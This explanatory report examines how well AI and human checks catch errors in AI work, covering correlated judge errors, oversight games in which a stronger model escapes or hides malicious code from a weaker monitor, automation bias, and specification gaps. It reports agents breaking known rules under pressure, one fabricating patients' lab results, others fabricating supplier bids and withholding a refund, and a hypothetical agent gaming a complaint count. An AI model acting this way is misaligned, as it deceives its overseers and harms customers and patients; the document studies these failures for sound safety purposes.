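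*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes in multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were more accurate models, even those from different companies.

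These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the correlation in the formula. But they matter for a judge that marks work against its own answers. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to any question it got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

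Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation (*r*) between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, a panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, which is 2.2 for this panel. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes.

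All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But he found a similar figure of two votes on RewardBench, which asks for the better of two answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. Changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

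Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss 2.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 4.5 per cent at 0.39. Both figures are several times the 1 per cent that independent checkers would miss, but less than half of what one checker misses alone. A second checker therefore helps if either checker's objection is enough to stop the work, though more correct work will also be rejected. A majority vote gives less protection, because an error that only one checker spots still gets through.

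### False confidence, or the only check that keeps up

Some researchers and practitioners fear that having AI check AI mainly produces false confidence. A manager who sees nine approvals will assume the work is very safe, when the nine may provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. The approvals are also least reliable when the AI that produced the work has learned to get them, as in the training runs at Google DeepMind. Kohli concludes that larger panels can't substitute for genuinely independent evaluation.

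Others reply that only AI checks can grow as fast as the work. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne describes companies with "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable". On this view, the realistic alternative to an imperfect AI check is often no check at all. In the same article, Elena Kvochko of Trustguard AI recommends having one system write and a separate one look for mistakes, as an editor does. Kenton and colleagues add that debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working, because the critic improves along with the model it criticises.

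The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an AI check can catch many errors and still justify much less confidence than people place in it. They differ on what happens as the producer becomes much more capable than the checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9 per cent of games.

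In one game, the Houdini hid a malicious function in a program and the Guard looked for it. In another, the Guard judged a debate. The other two games were Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating was 400 points above the Guard's. They allowed intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 90 per cent of the time, all three work only 73 per cent of the time.

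With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the hidden code and 9.4 per cent for the escape. All four rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With hidden code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked, though they were no better at concealing it.

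These are rough estimates from simplified games with models of 2025 or earlier, and a role-played escape may have little in common with a real one. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but capable models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, the large difference between games suggests that the form of the check matters as well as the checker's ability. If the estimates are even roughly right, a weaker AI system can't be the only safeguard against a much stronger one that is trying to get past it.

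Most AI-produced work isn't meant to deceive a checker, and the evidence for AI checking is better for this kind of work. But nearly all of that evidence comes from mathematics, code and questions with known answers, because researchers can't otherwise tell when the checker is wrong. A company that wants to use an AI judge on its own reports can plant a hundred known errors in them and count how many the judge misses. If a human reviewer and the judge each miss ten, the number missed by both could be anywhere from zero to ten, and the company can find out only by comparing which planted errors each one missed.

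## How well do people check AI work?

In September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG ran an AI-written summary reporting that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had only dressed up as a Viking for some pictures, and the model had misread one word. According to an essay in Social Europe, Norwegian newsrooms responded by having a person review AI output before publication. At the papers the essay's author works with, an editor now reads every summary.

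Checking a summary is a different task from writing one. A writer has to read the article, but an editor can read the summary without opening the article, and a sentence saying that Haaland has been shot looks normal on its own. A writer also knows when the summary is finished. An editor doesn't know whether the summary contains an error or where it might be, so unless she finds one, she has to decide when she has looked enough.

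Experienced reviewers also disagree about what is acceptable. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because the software disagrees makes an error of commission, while a programmer who overlooks a security hole because the scanner reported nothing makes an error of omission.

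*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical experts gave up a right answer after seeing an AI system's wrong one. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then after seeing the AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI system's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, so switching slightly increased their errors overall.

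The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the expert was wrong at first, so the rate among experts who were right at first and then received wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about.

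The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI system gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's. Views about AI made no significant difference in this experiment.

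Many laboratory results may exaggerate how much automation bias occurs at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing familiar work found much weaker bias or none. A professional with enough time and a reason to care probably checks AI work better than the average participant in these experiments, but not every company gives its reviewers enough time.

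### When errors are rare

Research on visual search suggests that an editor who reads summaries all day and finds nothing wrong for a month will be more likely to miss the next error. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this effect with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

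Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 in a session where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 12 per cent of the cancers in that session, compared with 30 per cent in normal work.

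Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

One reason people miss rare targets is that they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that there is nothing to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in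 misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

Suppose the editor reads 1,000 AI-written summaries and misses errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If 500 summaries are wrong, she catches 465 and misses 35. If a better model gets only 10 wrong, she catches 7 and misses 3. The number of wrong summaries has fallen by a factor of 50, but the number that reach readers has fallen by a factor of only about 12. If the paper then publishes twelve times as many summaries, its readers will see about as many errors as before.

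The editor also has to read more summaries to catch each error, about 143 now compared with roughly two before. Whether this is worth her time depends on how much harm an error would do, and a false report of a shooting does far more harm than a misspelt name.

In the example, fewer errors are published with the better model. The Social Europe essay therefore goes too far in concluding that reliable tools are the dangerous ones, if it means that a less reliable model would be safer. The danger is that people will assume a human check still catches 93 per cent of errors when it catches 70 per cent or fewer. These experiments used images, and people may check code and written reports differently. An argument may be harder to skim than an X-ray, but a reviewer may also stop following it.

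### Do explanations help?

Most early experiments found that an AI system's explanations didn't help reviewers notice its mistakes, though a bad explanation might have alerted them. Explanations either left over-reliance unchanged or increased it by making people accept more of the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the explanation took about as much work as reading the passage. Many people therefore accepted the AI's answer without checking it.

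Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI system. On easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted a wrong answer. On harder mazes, where people had more to gain from an explanation, explanations led them to accept fewer wrong answers. Making explanations easier to understand and paying people more for a right answer reduced over-reliance further.

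An explanation helps when it makes checking an answer much easier than finding it. For example, following a proposed route through a maze is much quicker than finding one. But three fluent paragraphs on why sales will rise next year may be as hard to check as the forecast itself, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that fluent explanations make answers seem more credible. For a report, a link to the exact sentence in a source is probably more useful than a longer account of the model's reasoning.

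### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for the whole increase. The paper's main estimate of the gain from AI, based on comparing developers with coworkers in the same months, was about 1.5 times.

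The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
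| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

If these shares and the total volume are measured from about the same starting period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The record doesn't show whether these silent approvals followed a careful reading.

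The share of pull requests that the company merged, or accepted into its code, gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the AI-written code had broken the product every week, there would probably have been more reverts.

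The flat rates are much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. The merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have stopped objecting. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Code that works now but will be hard to change later doesn't cause a revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

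*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) likewise found no robust rise in defect-related activity after open-source projects adopted AI. It counted bug fixes and reports labelled as bugs, so it too misses bugs that nobody has found.

### From written code to released software

More code doesn't lead to a proportional increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that three generations of AI tools together increased commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30 per cent.

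The 180 per cent figure for commits includes agents that work alone, but the 30 per cent figure for releases excludes them because they can't publish a release themselves. The same pattern appears without them. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 per cent but releases by only 20 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Using a model, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily AI output can replace human work. Near zero, extra AI output would be almost useless without more human work, so at 0.25 people remain a serious constraint.

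Review is only one possible bottleneck, because developers also have to test a product, polish it and decide whether anyone wants it. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI doesn't do well. AI tools also tend to write longer code, which inflates line counts. The study infers the bottleneck from a model. It doesn't measure review time, and it measures software quality only very indirectly.

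Developers' own estimates can't fill that gap. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. On average, they thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how long they spend checking AI work.

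METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits were 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. It believes the real gain is probably larger. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

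### What helps reviewers

A reviewer with access to the source material can form an opinion before seeing the AI system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing has also made people reject more right answers, and that people did best under the conditions they liked least. Deciding first doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 right answers.

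To do this, the editor would read the article and note its main facts before opening the summary. She would probably have caught the Haaland error, but she would also have done most of the work of writing a summary. That much work makes sense for a report of a shooting, but hardly for every football result.

Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation plants in the work to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they find. Airports in many countries do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays that were much more likely to contain a T, and circled the T after each response.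 The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. They also spent about 8 per cent longer before deciding a display had no T.

Further experiments showed that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common and depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. A reviewer who keeps finding planted arithmetic mistakes may therefore get no better at noticing that a program lets strangers read private messages. Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. An organisation can still use planted errors to find out how many errors of that type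 its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from merge and revert rates, but it has to remove all the planted errors afterwards.

Reviewing work in smaller pieces should help if it makes each check easier. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 while reviewers had less time for each one. But dividing the work doesn't always make people more thorough. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people half of a display at a time did not reduce how often they missed rare targets. Reviewing a program in pieces can also hide faults in how its parts work together. Each piece should therefore be small enough to understand but complete enough to check on its own, such as one function with its tests.

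Tools can also direct a reviewer's attention. Showing people which areas they hadn't looked at didn't help in the visual search experiments that Becker and colleagues review. OpenAI's study of critics showed that pointing to a specific alleged fault works better, at least for code. But a reviewer who sees three highlighted lines may barely read the rest and miss errors there. A company can test for this by planting errors that its tool doesn't highlight and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the tool.

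## Why can correct work still not be what was wanted?

An appliance company has 2,000 open complaints, and a manager tells an AI agent to halve the backlog within a month. The agent can write to customers, issue refunds, change a complaint's status and edit the company's website. A short program counts the open complaints and passes the work if there are 1,000 or fewer.

The agent could resolve 1,000 complaints by finding out what went wrong and fixing it. It could also close 1,000 complaints without answering them, or make complaining harder. All three methods pass the check. Staff already resolve 400 complaints a week, and about 400 new ones arrive. If the agent moves the complaint form behind a login page and 250 customers a week give up, the backlog will fall to 1,000 in four weeks. Even a reviewer who read every reply would find nothing wrong, because the staff answered those complaints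 properly.

### The argument for a gap

A check compares work with a stated criterion, but what a person wants also includes conditions that nobody stated. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the person got what they wanted.

The argument also holds only if work can meet the criterion while breaking an unstated condition. If the software let only customers close their complaints, the agent couldn't close them unanswered, and the same count would be much better evidence that the manager got what they wanted. The size of the gap between correct work and what was wanted therefore depends on both what the agent can do and how carefully the manager worded the instruction.

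Almost every request leaves something unstated, but not every unstated detail matters. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. A manager who asks an agent to answer complaints may not care which it answers first. She may have forgotten to mention a £50 refund limit. Or she may never have considered whether ten emails from one customer count as one complaint or ten, though she would have a view if someone asked. A more careful instruction would have included the refund limit, but not how to count the emails, because she hadn't decided that.

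A program needs a stated criterion to check work, but people can often recognise what they wanted when they see it. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". The manager would object to a thousand unanswered complaints even though she never prohibited them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade the output of language models, but had to grade some output before they knew what their criteria were. Comparing several attempts also helps people find their criteria. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), a grading guide can look complete until someone notices that the attempts differ in a way it doesn't cover.

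But the manager can judge only what she sees, and she won't see the customers who gave up at the login page. Seeing the work may also change what she wants. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people revised their criteria while reading outputs, and raises the question of how much they were just reacting to those particular outputs.

### Incomplete contracts

People gave each other incomplete instructions long before AI, usually without disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions to an AI system with contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out some exceptions, though it looks complete. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

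Contracts have gaps because the parties can't think of everything, and writing down what they do think of takes time. A court also can't enforce a condition if nobody can establish whether it was met. Sometimes the parties leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that similar reasons apply to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training. They conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

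Courts and social norms fill the gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves across a room, and knocks over a vase in its way. A person paid per box would walk round the vase, because her contract has an implied term against breaking things. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule couldn't replace her judgment. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, people might not care about the vase.

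This is a good reply to the argument for a gap, and it has become stronger since 2018 because language models learn a lot about social norms from text. A model can probably tell that closing complaints unread isn't what the manager meant. But Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models inferred 41.1 per cent of the requirements that a prompt left out, though newer models may well infer more. Prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement didn't consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models don't follow long lists reliably.

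### Ambiguity and unstated constraints

The gap in the complaints example can have five causes: an ambiguous instruction, unstated constraints, a measure used in place of the goal, unacceptable means or side effects, and an intent that is mistaken or changes.

The instruction is ambiguous because "backlog" could mean all open complaints or only those older than the company's 30-day deadline. An agent that answers the newest complaints first could halve the total while leaving every overdue complaint unanswered. Asking at the start which meaning was intended would prevent this, as it would with the request to remove duplicates from a list.

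A clear instruction can still leave out a constraint. For example, a company may require its legal team to handle every complaint about an injury, and a manager may not mention this to an AI agent because everyone in her department knows it. Putting the rule in a handbook for the agent to read may not be enough.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a second signature. When the user stated the rule, the models broke it in 4.7 per cent of runs. When the same rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2 per cent. These rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent when the researchers told the models not to stop until the job was done and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early.

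The models usually knew the rules they broke. Under this pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the model had seen the rule. In 87 of 98 violations that an AI judge examined, the model had written the rule down before breaking it. The averages don't show how much the models differed. Without the pressure, six of them broke document rules in at least half of the runs, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs to predict what a community would condemn and also weigh that condemnation against acting. The models that broke rules they had just written down were worse at the second than at the first.

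Some constraints apply to several agents together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe customer-service agents that each compensate the same customer within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. Each agent's payments would pass a check against its own limit.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The manager wanted fewer unhappy customers but asked for fewer open complaints. The count was a reasonable guide to how many customers were still unhappy as long as staff closed complaints only after dealing with them, but it stops being one if an AI agent lowers it by other means.

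Intercom uses a similar measure for its customer-service agent, Fin. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, a user objects that a customer's silence doesn't reliably show that the problem was solved, and asks Intercom to count customers who later start a new conversation. This would catch some failures, but not those where the customer gave up.

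Even a customer's acceptance can be a poor measure of how well a complaint was handled. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on complaints from simulated customers. In retail, customers accepted a resolution from Qwen3-32B 94 per cent of the time and from DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86 per cent of the time. But an AI judge rated DeepSeek's handling higher, at 3.68 out of 5 to Qwen's 3.30, and Qwen offered 63 per cent more compensation. Across the study, models often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. A shop that measured only acceptance would choose Qwen, though the judge's rating is also an imperfect measure.

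A measure can fail in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified, and each could occur in the complaints department:

- **Regressional:** The measure matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing luck or error. The employee who closed the most complaints may have received the easiest ones.
- **Extremal:** The measure works in the normal range but not beyond it. An employee who closes 40 complaints a day is probably helping more people than one who closes 30, but one who closes 1,000 can't be reading them.
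- **Causal:** Changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Satisfied customers send few follow-up messages, but blocking those messages doesn't satisfy anyone.
- **Adversarial:** Someone games the measure for their own benefit. A contractor paid per closed complaint could file fake ones and close them.

An imperfect measure may still be good enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. When extreme differences are common enough, pushing the measure higher can become useless or even harmful. Employees who close complaints by hand might wrongly close five a week, which hardly affects the count of open complaints. An agent that can close 1,000 with one command could distort the count far more. If the company tries ten agents and keeps the one with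 the lowest count, it will probably keep one that wrongly closed complaints in bulk.

A criterion that covers only part of what people want is safest when the worker has limited powers and isn't searching hard for the best score. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a formal result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that leaving out some of what people value can be catastrophic when a system optimises the rest as far as possible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economics of pay to suggest that it can be better to weaken or drop the reward for what is easy to measure. For example, teachers who are paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving.

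### Unacceptable means and side effects

An agent can achieve the real goal in a way that nobody would accept. It could satisfy 1,000 customers by falsely telling them that the supplier has promised free repairs. Its method can also cause harm elsewhere, as when it makes the complaint form hard to reach and the company may then not hear about a kettle that overheats.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help reach a target. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as possible "data entry errors" and replaced them with invented values that met the eligibility limit. A program that checked only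 the records would have found 55 eligible patients.

The models deliberately violated constraints in 0 to 62.8 per cent of runs. The instructions had stated these constraints, so a more complete specification would not have been enough to prevent the violations.

Profit targets have led to similar behaviour in simulated vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made a record profit while fabricating supplier bids. Checking only the final balance would have missed both deceptions. No real customer or supplier lost money, and the models might act differently in a real business.

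### When the intent is mistaken

The manager might get exactly what she intended and still be wrong to want it. If 800 of the complaints are about the same faulty kettle, answering each one politely leaves the kettle on sale. As soon as she saw the pattern, she might no longer want those replies, even though they were what she originally intended.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. The table applies them to the complaints.

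| What the agent follows | What it might do | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reduce the count to 1,000 by any method | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | Answer complaints properly, as the manager meant | People can intend something misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Answer angry customers first, because she usually does | People make bad choices, and their behaviour has many explanations |
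| Informed preferences | Report the faulty kettle, because she would want to know | Rational, informed people can still want to harm others |
| Interests | Do what is best for the manager | This may be unfair to other people |
| Values | Do what is morally right by the standards of a person or society | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, such as letting people direct the system unless this would harm others. He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

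The later options can avoid some of the earlier mistakes, but they are harder to check. A program can count complaints, and the manager can explain what she meant. But nobody can ask what she would want if she were fully informed, and people agree even less about what is morally right.

### Whose intent counts?

Gabriel compares these options mainly for one person and one AI system, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. The manager may want a low count before her bonus review, so closing complaints unanswered could be what she wants. But the complaints also involve her employer, who wants to keep its customers, and the customers, who want kettles that work. If validation means asking only the manager, closing complaints unanswered could pass that check too.

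*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Even if developers consider everyone, some people may not get what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that combining people's wishes requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with the result.

Within an organisation, it often helps to ask who has authority over a condition. The manager can decide which complaints to answer first, but she can't give consent on a customer's behalf. In the tasks that Lee and colleagues designed, the user never had the authority to lift the rule. Either someone else did, such as an approver or a customer, or nobody did. Yet the user's goal was the reason models gave most often for breaking a rule.

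Authority inside the company doesn't settle every conflict. The directors may themselves want complaining to be harder. Customers have no vote on that, so they have to rely on the law, public criticism or buying their kettles elsewhere.

### From the work to the worker

After a year of good replies, the manager may conclude that the agent aims to help customers. A system's aim can mean the result its behaviour keeps producing as circumstances change. The agent's record fits the aim of helping customers, but it also fits the aim of keeping the complaint count low or pleasing the manager. All three aims lead to the same behaviour as long as a good reply is the easiest way to close a complaint.

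Gabriel describes a general version of this problem, which Ng and Russell identified in 2000. Many different reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal, so collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help much. If each possible aim makes a good reply equally likely, a thousand good replies won't distinguish between those aims.

The useful evidence comes from situations where different aims lead to different behaviour. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5 per cent of rules when the user stated them and 66.0 per cent of the same rules when they were in a document. A company that always put its rules in the instruction would have seen the model follow almost all of them, and would have discovered the problem only after moving the rules to a handbook.

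Even a perfect result on difficult tests leaves considerable uncertainty about how often a model will fail. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on two versions of each of the 40 scenarios, and it committed no violations in the 80 runs. Treating each scenario as one observation, they calculated that the model's true failure rate could be as high as 8.81 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model with that failure rate would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing all 40 scenarios. The estimate applies only to scenarios like these, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work.

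A good record is still a reason to expect good work on similar tasks under similar conditions. But if the agent was never allowed to close a complaint without replying, its record is much weaker evidence of what it will do in its first week with that permission.

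## How can intent be turned into something that can be checked?

The manager who wanted half as many open complaints could have added that a complaint counts as closed only if the customer received a reply and did not write again within two weeks. A program can check both conditions, so closing complaints unread would no longer pass. Lahiri calls this intent formalization, which means turning an informal request into specifications that a machine can check. He wants language models to draft the specifications, because most software has none and verification tools can't work without them.

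### From single examples to complete descriptions

Specifications differ in how much behaviour they settle. Lahiri describes a range with four main forms.

| Form | Example | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | The inputs somebody listed | Thinking of the inputs that matter |
| Code contract | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input | Every input the program receives in use | A slower program, and a warning only when the fault occurs |
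| Logical specification | The same condition, proved for all lists | Every possible input | Learning a language such as Dafny and helping the solver |
| Domain-specific language | A description of a network message, from which a compiler generates the program that reads it | Everything the description states | Building a language that suits only one kind of task |

A code contract is a condition that the computer tests whenever the program runs. A contract about a function's result is called a postcondition. The forms can be used together, since a few tests can expose a bad postcondition before anyone tries to prove that it holds. Lahiri contrasts all four forms with tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, which organises requirements written in ordinary English. Those requirements help people keep track of what they asked for, but no program can check code against them.

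The stronger forms also require more work before they bring any benefit, whereas a test takes a few minutes to write and is useful immediately. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, a salesman for such techniques describes offering clients a project that would take four times as long and cost eight times as much, and says most don't call back. AI systems have made proofs much cheaper, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

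### Asking where the programs disagree

The request "find the shared elements from two lists" is ambiguous. If the lists are [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], the answer could be [2] or [2, 2]. Few users would think of mentioning this, but most could answer if someone asked. TiCoder, the tool mentioned earlier that shows users sample results, finds questions of this kind automatically. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced it, and it works as follows:

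1. The user describes the function.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
5. It shows the user this test and asks whether the result is right. The user can answer yes, no or "undefined", meaning that the function doesn't have to handle that input.
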